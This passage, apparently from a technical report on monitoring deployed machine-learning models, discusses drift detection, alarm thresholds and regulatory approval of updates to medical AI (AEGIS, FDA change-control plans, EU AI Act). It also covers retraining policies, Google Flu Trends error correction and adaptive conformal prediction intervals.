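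The first alarm was also partly due to chance. Precision fell to 0.68 at step 6 and recovered to 0.75 at the next step, and the alarm stayed off until step 10. This happened because the detector evaluated each step separately, whereas a cumulative-sum chart would have combined evidence from several steps.

Lafrance and colleagues propose simulating such changes before a model goes into use. When they weakened the links for each of the five most influential inputs in turn, only the change to "interference with work" caused a lasting failure. An organisation that knew this could regularly check whether answers about interference with work still meant what they used to. The method can't detect such a change when it happens, and it depends on somebody thinking of the right scenario.

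### Substitutes for late outcomes

Solozobov, an independent researcher, tested a way to monitor a model without knowing outcomes, using 590,540 online card transactions. Customers may take days or weeks to report a fraudulent charge, so outcomes arrive late in fraud detection too. He trained a simple model on the first 30 days of data and altered the data from the next five 30-day periods in known ways. His monitor combined changes in inputs, changes in scores, and the model's uncertainty.

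The monitor responded in all five periods when he added random noise to some of the inputs, and again when he changed the inputs and the fraud labels together. It responded in none when he changed only the labels, by marking more and more frauds as legitimate. It could not have detected this change, because it relied only on the inputs and how the model processed them, and neither had changed.

The alarms were also a poor guide to harm. In the first period with noisy inputs, the monitor responded clearly, although the noise barely changed the model's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity (0.179, against 0.178 without the noise). With altered labels, F1 eventually fell to 0.008, but the monitor did not respond. The model was weak and the changes were artificial, so the exact figures matter little. But an organisation that relied on such a monitor could investigate a harmless change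 and miss one that made the model's predictions nearly useless.

Solozobov lists other substitutes that could respond to concept drift, though he did not test them. An organisation could compare the predictions of several models, or count complaints and overrides. But models trained on the same old data may all be wrong in the same way, and complaints may rise for reasons unrelated to the model.

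An approximate outcome that arrives sooner may also be able to replace a late one. The review *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to extract diagnoses from radiologists' reports and compares them with an imaging model's predictions. When the two disagree, staff inspect the case and feed the confirmed result back into the monitoring. A report can be wrong, and the language model can misread it. If the radiologist saw the imaging model's prediction before writing the report, agreement between the two is weaker evidence that the prediction was right, because automation bias may have influenced the radiologist.

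Organisations using these methods still need to check some real outcomes. Solozobov recommends doing so at intervals shorter than the longest undetected failure they are willing to accept. This works only if the outcomes have occurred by the time of the check. A fraud team can telephone a random sample of customers the next day, but a hospital cannot know today whether a patient will return in four weeks.

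### Failures in one group of patients

An average can hide a serious failure even after all the outcomes have arrived. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an algorithm that is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% accurate in another. This seemingly unimportant difference could arise if accuracy fell from 85% to 65% for a tenth of the patients and stayed the same for everyone else.

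The cumulative-sum chart described above would probably miss a rise in failures confined to a small subgroup. Suppose the failure rate doubles from 10% to 20% in a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the patients. The overall rate rises only to 11%, and the chart's total drifts upwards only if that rate exceeds about 14.5%. A separate chart for the subgroup would detect the change, but with one such patient a day it would need about 53 days of cases, plus the 30-day delay.

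The hospital also has to know which subgroup to chart. If it checks 20 subgroups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%, assuming the checks are independent.

Singh and colleagues propose a method called SHIFT that doesn't require listing the subgroups in advance. It first tests whether performance has dropped by more than a set amount in any subgroup above a minimum size. It tests separately for drops due to changes in the inputs and drops due to changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. If it finds a drop, it tests which variables could explain it. This could help a hospital correct the algorithm for the affected patients without changing it for everyone else.

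Experts choose the minimum group size and the minimum drop before the test. Singh and colleagues consider this essential because alarms about trivial changes lead to alarm fatigue. As a result, SHIFT does not look for failures in groups below the minimum size. It also needs outcomes from both periods, so it cannot detect a failure until those outcomes arrive.

### Quick detection and false alarms

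Before setting an alarm level, an organisation must decide what counts as failure. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) distinguishes between testing whether performance has declined and testing whether it is below a fixed minimum. Version 1 of the Epic sepsis model seems to have performed poorly in Michigan from the start, so comparing its later performance with its first months at the hospital might have shown no decline. Comparing it with a fixed minimum, or with the figures Epic had published, would have revealed the problem.

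A detector that distinguishes normal from abnormal cases well may still be slow to raise an alarm. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compares detectors that look for changes in the environments of reinforcement learning systems. The one that ranked abnormal situations best took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm, because its threshold was the highest score it had given any normal situation in earlier tests. When the failure was a delay in the system's observations, that detector took 323 steps and had an AUROC of 0.70. Another detector took only 73 steps, but its AUROC was 0.53, so it could barely tell the failure from normal operation.

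For the readmission algorithm, we can estimate the downside of a stricter alarm level. Each figure is an average for a chart that starts at zero.

| Alarm level | Cases before a false alarm | Cases to detect a rise to 20% | Time to detect it, including the 30-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 630 | 53 | 35 days |
| 5 | 5,400 | 97 | 40 days |

At 10 patients a day, the lower level gives about six false alarms a year and the higher one gives about two every three years. When a real failure happens, the higher level delays the alarm until the algorithm has advised another 44 patients, four or five of whom return to hospital because of the failure. If staff have to investigate every alarm, and real failures happen only once every few years, the higher level seems clearly better. The lower one would be easier to justify if a failure meant a death instead of a second hospital stay.

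## Approving updates to a medical model: US and EU rules and the AEGIS procedure

When monitoring shows that a model used as a medical device is failing, its maker may need a regulator's permission to correct it. Software counts as a medical device when its maker intends it to diagnose disease or guide treatment. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with machine learning since 1995, and that makers generally lock the models.

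Makers lock models because a regulator's decision rests on tests of one version. If a sepsis model kept learning from its patients, hospitals would soon be using a version that nobody had tested. Locking a model also lets anyone investigating an error know which version produced it. But if every correction needs a new application, makers have a reason to put off small corrections.

### Changes planned in advance in the United States

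A predetermined change control plan lets a maker get permission for future changes when it applies to sell the device. The FDA floated the idea in a discussion paper in 2019, issued final guidance on AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the changes the maker intends to make and their limits.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, including the results a new version must achieve.
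- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

The maker of a sepsis model for intensive care might plan to retrain it every three months on data from new patients, using the same inputs, and to release a new version only if its sensitivity has not dropped by more than a set amount. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release any version that meets these conditions without another submission.

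The ordinary rules still apply to changes the plan doesn't describe and to versions that fail the planned tests. The maker can't use the plan to give the device a new purpose, such as predicting heart attacks, and generally needs a new submission to change the plan itself. The plan permits updates but doesn't require them, so the maker can leave a deteriorating model as it is.

### The European rules

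In the EU, a medical model has to comply with the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which already applies, and the AI Act, which adds duties for high-risk systems. Khan and Saeed (2026) explain in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* that these systems include AI devices that need an outside body's assessment under the MDR.

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to a system. The assessment checks that the system meets the law's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the original assessment do not count as substantial.

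This resembles the American plan, but Afdideh and colleagues point out that no EU law yet offers a full equivalent. The MDR has no such mechanism, so a change that needs no new assessment under the AI Act may still need one under the MDR. It is also unclear in practice which changes count as substantial modifications.

Article 15(4) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that continue to learn after sale to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. Providers must also take appropriate measures against any loops that remain. The article doesn't prescribe a method, such as keeping a hold-out group. Its wording fits online learning better than a locked model that its maker retrains once a year, although yearly retraining on data from treated patients can cause the same problem.

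The AI Act and the MDR both require monitoring after sale. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect performance data and keep their technical documentation up to date (*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, 2026). The MDR requires manufacturers to have a surveillance plan setting out how they will actively gather and evaluate data from use (*The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, 2025).

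The AI Act's high-risk duties, including human oversight under Article 14, do not yet apply to medical devices. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them by a year to 2 August 2028. For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as prioritising emergency calls, the duties apply from 2 December 2027. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives both dates. According to Khan and Saeed, the amendment also lets the European Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where product law, such as the MDR, already gives equivalent protection.

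China's National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) covers updates as part of supervising a device throughout its life. In its 2022 guideline, it asks manufacturers for evidence on every stage from the first requirements to later software updates, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (Liu and Yu, 2026).

### Why gradual decline goes unreported

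Regulators also collect reports of adverse events, such as injuries and malfunctions, but these reveal little about a model that is slowly getting worse. If a sepsis model's sensitivity falls from 70% to 60%, it misses 40 of every 100 patients with sepsis instead of 30. Each of the ten extra misses looks just like the 30 that were expected, so only someone who counts all the cases can see the decline.

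A review by Babic and others, cited by Afdideh and colleagues, found 943 adverse events involving 823 AI devices in the FDA's database between 2010 and 2023, little more than one per device in 14 years. The reviewers judged the system insufficient for assessing whether such devices are safe and effective, partly because covariate shift and concept drift don't count as adverse events.

### How AEGIS judges a new version

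Neither the American guidance nor the EU laws specify how large a loss of accuracy should block an update. Afdideh and colleagues at the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden developed AEGIS, a procedure for making such decisions by rules fixed in advance. They tried it on a sepsis model built from the records of 20,336 intensive-care patients at one hospital.

At each iteration, the software adds a batch of patients to the training data and retrains the model. It then tests the new version on the same 4,067 patients each time, so that the scores of different versions are comparable. It never uses these patients for training. The software runs the following checks in order and stops at the first one the new version fails.

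| Check | Decision if the version fails |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity is at least 0.65 | Reject |
| Sensitivity is at least 0.66, specificity is at least 0.60, and sensitivity is no more than 0.015 below that of the first approved version | Clinical review, in which people decide |
| The drift score is not between 0.30 and 0.70, and there are no concerns about fairness or explainability | Conditional approval, with closer monitoring |

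A version that passes all the checks is approved. The order of the checks ensures that an unsafe version is rejected even if it also has a problem that would normally lead only to closer monitoring.

The software has a separate alarm for the version already in use. It tests the last fully approved version on the newest batch and raises the alarm if sensitivity is below 0.65, if sensitivity is more than about 0.02 to 0.03 below that version's score on the fixed test patients, or if the drift score is above 0.90. A new version can therefore be approved while the old one sets off the alarm. But if a hospital is using a version that received only conditional approval, the software still tests the last fully approved version, even though the conditionally approved one needs closer monitoring.

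The drift score measures how many of the model's inputs have changed. For each of 34 inputs, the software runs a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the input's distribution in the new batch with its distribution in earlier data. Let F(x) be the share of patients whose value is x or lower. The test finds the largest gap between the two distributions:

D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

If 60% of earlier patients but only 45% of new ones had a heart rate of 90 or lower, the gap at 90 would be 0.15. D is the largest such gap at any heart rate, and the test calculates how likely a D that large would be if nothing had changed.

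Running 34 tests would produce some false positives, so the software applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. To keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5%, an input would need a p-value below about 0.0015 to count as changed. The drift score is the share of the 34 inputs that count as changed, so 14 changed inputs give a score of 0.412.

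The checks on the new version respond to a drift score between 0.30 and 0.70, and the alarm responds to a score above 0.90. Afdideh and colleagues left the range from 0.70 to 0.90 as a buffer so that small fluctuations would not switch the response back and forth. But as a result, a new version with a score of 0.80 can get full approval without an alarm, while one with a score of 0.50 gets conditional approval.

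### Sepsis iterations 6 to 10

The first version, iteration 0, had a sensitivity of 0.723, which became the reference for later versions. The next five iterations used ordinary patients from the same hospital, had drift scores of zero, and were all approved. For iterations 6 to 10, the researchers designed each batch to produce a particular decision.

| Iteration | New batch | Drift score | Sensitivity | Specificity | Result |
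|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,626 patients, half from another hospital | 0.412 | 0.809 | 0.881 | Conditional approval |
| 7 | 3,000 ordinary patients | 0.000 | 0.702 | 0.950 | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 patients with all 34 inputs distorted | 1.000 | 0.697 | 0.956 | Approval and alarm |
| 9 | 3,000 ordinary patients | 0.029 | 0.824 | 0.856 | Approval |
| 10 | 25,000 patients with corrupted inputs and outcomes | 1.000 | 0.428 | 0.999 | Rejection and alarm |

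In iteration 6, the data from the other hospital's patients differed on 14 of the 34 inputs. In iteration 7, sensitivity was above both fixed minimums but 0.021 below the reference, and the permitted gap was 0.015. In iteration 10, the researchers marked 80% of the new sepsis cases as healthy and 30% of the healthy patients as having sepsis, and added heavy noise to every input. These records made up just over half of the training data. The new version missed most cases of sepsis, and the released version failed on the same batch.

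Iteration 8 was approved even though its sensitivity was 0.026 below the reference. By the published rules it should have gone to clinical review, as iteration 7 did with a smaller loss. Afdideh and colleagues write that iteration 8 passed every check, but they also acknowledge that it would have gone to review based on the comparison with the reference. They attribute the approval to a "gold-standard deferral" that comes with the alarm. They do not define this term in the article's main text, so the approval remains unexplained.

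The alarm may suspend the comparison because a failing version needs replacing quickly. Afdideh and colleagues argue that a risk to current patients strengthens the case for releasing the new version. But here the new version's score came from ordinary patients, and only 100 of its 20,994 training records contained the distorted values, so it had probably not learned to handle them any better than the old version. If the distortion were real, perhaps because a laboratory had changed its units, releasing the new version would not fix it.

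The difference between 0.697 and 0.702 is tiny. If sepsis was as common among the test patients as in the first training set, about 360 of them had it, and the two versions differed by about two patients. The permitted loss of 0.015 is about five patients. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the test patients, iteration 7 went to clinical review in only 59% of the samples. For tests with fewer than about 500 patients, they recommend using confidence intervals in practice, so that a version passes only if the lower end of the interval is acceptable.

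The researchers describe iteration 9 as a recovery, but its false alarms had more than tripled since iteration 8, from 4.4% to 14.4% of patients without sepsis. If 9% of patients have sepsis, the share of correct alerts would drop from about 60% to 36%. Nurses who already receive too many alerts would probably object. The version was approved without review because the rules compare only sensitivity with the reference and require only that specificity stay above 0.60.

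Most of these swings seem to come from the alert threshold. AUROC was between 0.912 and 0.922 in all five iterations, so each version ranked patients about equally well. The software picks a new threshold at every retraining, aiming for 75% sensitivity in the training data. Even in iteration 10, choosing the threshold on uncorrupted data would probably have restored much of the lost sensitivity. A reviewer who saw only the "reject" decision could miss this simple correction.

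In the sepsis trial, every batch stayed in the training data even when the version trained on it was rejected, so iteration 11 would have started with 25,000 corrupted records. In the general AEGIS design, by contrast, experts review a batch before it joins the training data. The trial ended at iteration 10, so it did not test how the model would recover.

### Telling two hospitals apart

An artificial batch that triggers the intended decision shows that the rules work as written, but not that the drift score can detect a real change. The researchers tested the drift score separately by drawing 100 batches of each size from the original hospital and another 100 from a second hospital. AUROC here is the probability that a batch from the second hospital had a higher drift score than one from the first.

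| Patients per batch | AUROC | Average drift score, second hospital | Second-hospital batches scoring at least 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0% |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0% |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 11% |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 100% |

No batch from the original hospital reached 0.30, so there were no false alarms. In batches of 100 patients, the score separated the two hospitals perfectly but never triggered a response. A hospital that collected data from 10 patients a day would need 50 days to fill a batch of 500.

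The drift score rises with batch size even though the difference between the hospitals stays the same, because larger samples make smaller differences statistically significant. If the earlier data are plentiful and the overall significance level is 5%, an input counts as changed when D exceeds roughly 1.9/√n, where n is the number of patients in the batch. The threshold is 0.38 for 25 patients, 0.19 for 100 and 0.085 for 500. A hospital would therefore need to set its drift-score limit for the batch size it uses, or combine several batches. For 100 patients, a limit of 0.05 might have worked well, since the average score was 0.15 for the second hospital and 0.001 for the first.

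Like other monitors that use only input data, the drift score cannot detect concept drift. The alarm can still go off when the released version does worse on new patients, but only after their outcomes are known. Afdideh and colleagues leave direct detection of concept drift to future work.

The AEGIS paper also says that its thresholds are illustrative and that a real manufacturer would have to derive its own from a formal risk analysis. The sepsis model could not serve as an early warning, because it uses measurements from the patient's entire stay in intensive care, including the length of the stay. Its high AUROC is therefore not evidence that it would help doctors. The Epic model's figures similarly looked better when they included scores from after treatment had begun.

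### When a better version fails the test

A fixed test set makes versions comparable, but a model can score lower on it because it has adapted. AEGIS's second trial, on outlining brain tumours in scans, is an example. The researchers measured performance with the Dice score, which is 1 when the model's outline matches an expert's exactly and 0 when there is no overlap. All 200 test patients had already been treated for their tumours, while the later training batches came from patients who had not yet had surgery.

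Iteration 7 scored 0.742 on the test patients and was approved. The next five versions, trained on more and more scans from before surgery, scored between 0.723 and 0.698. All five were rejected because this trial allowed no drop in score from the last approved version. Yet iterations 8 to 11 scored between 0.90 and 0.93 on the newest batches, slightly above iteration 7's 0.892. The scans in those batches may have been easier, so this doesn't prove that the later versions were better. But the test set included no patients scanned before surgery, so it would be the wrong basis for rejecting these versions if the device were meant for such patients.

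Concept drift would create the same problem in a sepsis model. A version that had correctly learned a new relation between inputs and outcomes would do worse on test patients from before the change, and the procedure might reject it. A maker therefore has to update the test set when medical practice changes and retest the old version on it so the comparison stays fair.

Allowing each version a small loss carries a different risk, because the losses can add up. The researchers found that if they accepted a drop of 0.019 from the last approved version, iteration 8 would just pass. Its score would become the new reference, so iteration 9 would need to reach only 0.704, and all five versions would be approved in turn. By iteration 12, the score would have fallen by 0.044, more than twice the permitted loss. The sepsis trial avoided this by comparing each version with the first approved one. Makers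 who compare each version with the last approved one also need a fixed reference like this.

### Retraining, alerting or rolling back

AEGIS is used to decide what to do with a new version of a model, but someone must first decide whether to retrain. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of making this choice on 13 data streams, including electricity prices, flight delays and insect sensors. None of the data were medical, but the study is useful because it tested alerts and rollbacks alongside retraining.

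Their policy, called RAR, retrains a model only when a detector has signalled a change, enough recent outcomes are known, and accuracy has dropped by a set amount. If the detector has signalled a change but the other conditions are not met, the software alerts a person and keeps the current model. A newly trained model first handles a fifth of the cases and then all of them, while the old one runs in the background for comparison. Software engineers call this kind of trial a canary. If the new model does clearly worse or the inputs look corrupted, RAR restores the old one (a rollback).

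The researchers scored each policy by its correct predictions minus the cost of its actions:

score = correct predictions − ρ × (retrainings + 0.05 × alerts + 0.2 × rollbacks)

Here ρ is the number of wrong predictions considered as bad as one retraining. If ρ is 100, retraining is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 100 wrong predictions.

The researchers expected RAR to beat simpler policies in most conditions, but it did not. When one retraining counted the same as one error, the policy that scored best on every stream was one that retrained either at regular intervals or whenever the detector signalled a change. RAR did better when each retraining counted as many errors. On four streams, it beat regular retraining, detector-triggered retraining and never retraining within a certain range of values. For data on forest cover, that range was 146 to 1,706 errors per retraining. Frequent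 retraining was better below the range, and never retraining was better above it.

Retraining a medical device is expensive because it requires expert labels, validation and sometimes a regulator's approval. That may favour a cautious policy like RAR. However, a hospital can't apply these ranges directly, because the score weights all errors equally and a missed case of sepsis is much worse than a false alert.

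The researchers tested rollback in a situation meant to show its value. They subtly corrupted flight data by changing the units of some values and deleting others. After the corruption began, RAR rolled back a poorly performing model in 22 of 30 runs, but it still scored 25,819 points lower than simple detector-triggered retraining on a stream of about 539,000 flights. This was partly because RAR trained its new models on fewer examples, since it used only cases from after the suspected change and did not wait for all their outcomes.

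Removing the canary from RAR, which also removed rollbacks, raised the score on 11 of the 13 streams when retraining costs were low, because many of the new models that failed the trial would have been improvements. The researchers planned to measure how much damage each bad model does with and without a canary, but stopped because some models had too few later cases to judge them by. The canary may still be worth having where one bad release could injure patients.

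The results for alerts were mixed. On electricity data with an artificial sudden change, RAR retrained 60 times before the change across 30 runs, compared with 510 times for detector-triggered retraining. It also avoided many apparently unnecessary retrainings on the other four artificially altered streams, but it scored lower on four of the five. The researchers' predictions of the most common response to each type of drift were mostly wrong. For example, they expected sudden drift to lead to the most retrainings, but it led to the fewest.

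Caution also takes time. With the study's settings, the number of cases needed for one complete update was

800 + 1,890 + (800 + 1,500) + (800 + 600) = 6,390

Outcomes arrive 800 cases late, and the software needs 1,890 of them before it retrains. The two stages of the canary then need another 1,500 and 600 cases, each with the same 800-case delay. If the data change again before the update is complete, the new model may already be out of date. When each retraining counted as one error, RAR clearly beat detector-triggered retraining on two of the three streams where changes were far enough apart, and on none of the four where they were too close together. With a different type of model, RAR lost on one of those two streams.

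At 10 patients a day, a hospital would need 21 months to collect 6,390 cases, so it would have to use much smaller samples and accept weaker evidence that the new version is better. It could save some time by running both versions on every patient from the start and hiding the new version's scores from staff.

The right response also depends on the cause of the failure. Retraining is appropriate when the relation between inputs and outcomes has really changed, provided the outcomes are reliable and treatment feedback has not distorted them. If there are signs of a change but too few outcomes, an alert should lead someone to check a sample of recent cases. Rolling back helps if the new version is the problem. In RAR, rollback was possible only during the canary, so the study does not show how well it works months after a release, when the old version may also be out of date. If the inputs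 are corrupted, both versions receive the same bad data, so the hospital needs to repair the data before retraining.

After corruption, the software also needs a rule for when retraining may resume. RAR waits until the inputs have been clean for a while, rather than for a fixed number of cases. In the planned test, neither approach was still blocking retraining when the real change came, so the test could not show a difference. The researchers then built a new stream in which the timing would matter. The fixed wait blocked retraining through the change in all 30 runs and averaged 62% accuracy, while RAR's rule never did and averaged 67%. They present this only as proof that such a rule can help, since they designed the stream to produce the effect.

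### When neither version is safe

In iteration 10 of the sepsis trial, AEGIS rejected the new version, and the released version set off an alarm. Afdideh and colleagues consider this the most serious result AEGIS can produce and say it requires more than an ordinary rollback, including escalation to the regulator. They do not specify what should run in the meantime.

The hospital should switch the alerts off and use its fallback. For sepsis, nurses could calculate a standard early warning score from measurements such as pulse, temperature and breathing rate. AEGIS bases its minimum sensitivity of 0.65 on published results for such scores, so a model below that minimum will probably miss more cases than the fallback. The nurses should take the measurements at the bedside, because a score that software calculates from the hospital's records could be wrong for the same reason as the model. An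 earlier version of the model is a suitable fallback only if it passes the safety checks on current patients.

Staff need to know that the alerts are off. The model can keep running in the background, where its scores do not affect treatment, so that the hospital can compare those scores with outcomes. The hospital can turn the alerts back on once a version of the model has met the minimum on checked data from recent patients.

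## Correcting a forecast from its own errors: Google Flu Trends

Organisations that use procedures like AEGIS respond to failure by producing a new version of a model and deciding whether to release it. An organisation can also leave the model unchanged and use the errors in its recent forecasts to correct the next one. This would have helped Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu activity in the US and other countries from 2008 to 2015.

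The CDC collects weekly reports from nearly 3,000 health care providers on the share of their patients who have a flu-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. It publishes its first figure six days after the week ends and revises it for several weeks as late reports come in. Flu Trends estimated the same share from Google searches and had its estimate ready when the week ended.

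*Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance, reports that Google built the model by comparing 50 million common search queries with past CDC figures and keeping the 45 that matched best. The CDC figures had only 1,152 data points, so many queries could fit them by chance. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reports that the developers had to weed out searches about high school basketball, which rise and fall with the seasons as flu does. The first version missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which did not follow the usual winter pattern, and Google revised the model that year.

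Lazer and colleagues found that the revised version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013. Its estimates were more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 season and reached more than double the CDC's figures in the next season. Google revised the model again in August 2013 and August 2014, then stopped publishing estimates in August 2015.

One week's error in Google Flu Trends helped predict the next week's, and the size and direction of the errors varied with the time of year. Anyone with the published figures could have used these patterns to improve the estimates.

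### How much a correction would have helped

Lazer and colleagues compared Flu Trends with two alternatives. The first used only older CDC figures and the time of year, and its mean absolute error was 0.311, against 0.486 for Flu Trends. The second added Flu Trends and its recent errors to those inputs, and its error was 0.232, less than half that of Flu Trends alone.

Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, defend the service. They point out that Google meant it to supplement official surveillance, and that earlier critics compared its estimates with final CDC figures, which nobody had when the estimates were made. They corrected each Flu Trends estimate with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. Its inputs were that estimate and the CDC and Flu Trends figures from the previous three weeks. They used only data that would have been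 available in the week being estimated.

The table gives mean squared errors for the US and its ten health regions. The last column shows the errors of a standard statistical forecast made from CDC figures alone.

| Season | Flu Trends | Flu Trends, corrected | CDC figures alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 0.546 | 0.214 | 0.317 |
| 2011–12 | 0.355 | 0.152 | 0.187 |
| 2012–13 | 5.753 | 0.617 | 0.431 |
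| 2013–14 | 0.290 | 0.221 | 0.273 |
| 2014–15 | 0.342 | 0.268 | 0.420 |

Outside 2012–13, the correction reduced the error by 44%. In 2012–13 it removed 89% of the error (the paper's abstract gives 80%), but a forecaster who ignored Flu Trends would have done better still. In the other four seasons, the search data added useful information once corrected for bias. Google's own revisions seem to have achieved less. Kandula and Shaman found that the final model, from 2014, did not markedly improve on earlier ones.

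They also write that the corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's first figures for the same week, but their results don't seem to support this. The corrected estimates had a mean squared error of 0.215, while the first figures had 0.143 over a slightly longer period that also excluded 2012–13. The advantage of the corrected estimates was that they were available about a week earlier.

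### Why the estimates ran high

One explanation for the errors is that news coverage of flu led healthy people to search for it. *Social media* attributes the errors to this and to the model's inability to distinguish flu from illnesses with similar symptoms. Heavy coverage may well have contributed to the extreme errors of 2012–13, but Lazer and colleagues object that it can't explain two years of overestimates and that the model had handled earlier flu scares.

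"The Parable of Google Flu" names changes to Google's search engine as a more likely cause. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Both changes could have produced more flu searches for the same amount of flu, which would be concept drift. The first came shortly before the long run of overestimates. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, were also closely correlated with the model's errors. This evidence is only suggestive, because Google never published the model's 45 queries and outsiders could not check whether they included the affected searches.

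Choosing 45 queries from 50 million may also have left the model with some that matched flu data only by chance. This is a good explanation for the failure in 2009, but chance matches alone would not obviously make the model overestimate flu for two years.

Anyone repairing the model would need to know which explanation was right, but the estimates could be improved without knowing this, because the errors were visible whatever their cause.

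### Subtracting recent errors

The simplest correction is to subtract the average of recent errors. Suppose Flu Trends was too high by 1.8, 2.1, 1.9 and 2.2 percentage points in the last four weeks. The average is 2.0, so if this week's estimate is 6.5%, the corrected estimate is 4.5%.

This correction works only for persistent errors. If the model is usually right but was 2 points too high in one of the four weeks by chance, the correction lowers this week's estimate by half a point for no reason. It also lags behind changing errors. If the overestimate grows by half a point each week as an epidemic builds, a four-week average leaves the estimate 1.25 points too high, even if official figures arrive immediately. When the overestimate shrinks again, the correction subtracts too much.

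Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025), in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*, analyse a version that gives more weight to newer errors. Let f(t) be the model's forecast, y(t) the outcome, and c(t) the correction added to the forecast. After each outcome, the correction changes by a fraction k of the error that remained:

c(t+1) = c(t) − k × (f(t) + c(t) − y(t))

If the model is always 2 points too high and k is 0.2, the correction goes from 0 to −0.4, then −0.72, then −0.98. After ten weeks, it removes about 1.8 of the 2 points. This method is a very limited kind of online learning, since it updates one number and does not learn which action to take.

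Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the average corrected forecast approaches the average outcome in the long run, however the data change, provided the model's errors stay within some limit and k is not too large. But forecasts can be unbiased without being accurate, for example if they are 5 points too high in half of all weeks and 5 points too low in the other half.

Errors in different groups can also cancel each other out, so the researchers tested a separate correction for each ethnic or marital-status group on a model that predicted how long patients would stay in a Boston hospital. Each group's bias disappears in the long run if the group appears often enough, but correcting a group that makes up 1% of patients takes about 100 times as many patients overall as it would if that group were the only one. The correction also uses recorded outcomes as they are, so if an insurer applied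 it to a tool like nH Predict, it would learn from stays that ended only because payment had stopped.

### Adaptive conformal inference

A health department may also need to know how far to trust a flu estimate. It can put a prediction interval around each estimate, which is a range meant to contain the true figure in a stated share of weeks, such as 90%. Conformal prediction, in its simplest form, finds the size that 90% of past errors did not exceed. If that size is 1.2 percentage points and this week's estimate is 4.5%, the interval runs from 3.3% to 5.7%. The method relies on new errors resembling old ones, so if errors are growing, the intervals will miss the true figure too often.

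Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, address this by changing the percentage after every outcome. Let a be the target miss rate and a(t) the current setting, so that the interval is wide enough for a share 1 − a(t) of past errors. Let miss(t) be 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. Then

a(t+1) = a(t) + g × (a − miss(t))

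where g is the step size. With a = 0.10 and g = 0.05, a miss moves the setting from 0.10 to 0.055, and the next interval has to be wide enough for 94.5% of past errors. A hit moves it from 0.10 to 0.105, which makes the next interval slightly narrower. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the setting stays level only if one interval in ten misses.

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up these steps. After T outcomes, the difference between the actual miss rate and the target is

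(a(1) − a(T+1)) / (gT)

The setting always stays between −g and 1 + g. If it drops below 0, the interval becomes infinitely wide and cannot miss, so the setting rises again. If it goes above 1, the interval is empty and must miss, so the setting falls. Because the setting starts at 0.10, much nearer the lower limit, the miss rate in this example can be at most 3/T above the target but up to 19/T below it, whatever the data.

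After 1,000 weeks, the miss rate would have to be between 8.1% and 10.3%. After 108 weeks, the length of the period in which Flu Trends overestimated flu, it could be anywhere from zero to 12.8%. These are worst-case limits, and Gibbs and Candès show that the method should do better after running for a while if the data change only slowly.

They tested it with a much smaller step of 0.005. In one test, they predicted daily swings in share prices. The method kept coverage close to 90% for all 12 stocks they examined, including the American mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Intervals with a fixed setting clearly failed for at least the four stocks the researchers showed. In the other test, they predicted votes for Joe Biden in about 3,000 counties in 2020, going from east to west to imitate election night. Coverage with a fixed setting dropped sharply when the results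 moved to a new time zone, while the adaptive method stayed near 90%.

### What the guarantee leaves out

An interval can contain the true value and still be too wide to be useful. A system that gave infinitely wide intervals nine times in ten and empty ones the rest of the time would meet the 10% target for misses exactly. In the flu example, three misses in a row would take the setting from 0.10 to −0.035, and the next seven intervals would be infinitely wide. The department would learn only that between 0% and 100% of patients had a flu-like illness. With a step of 0.005, the intervals would become infinitely wide only after 23 consecutive misses, but they would also adapt more slowly to a real change.

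Intervals also tend to be wide if the underlying model is poor. Gibbs and Candès recommend refitting the model on recent data to keep the intervals narrow, so the method does not replace retraining.

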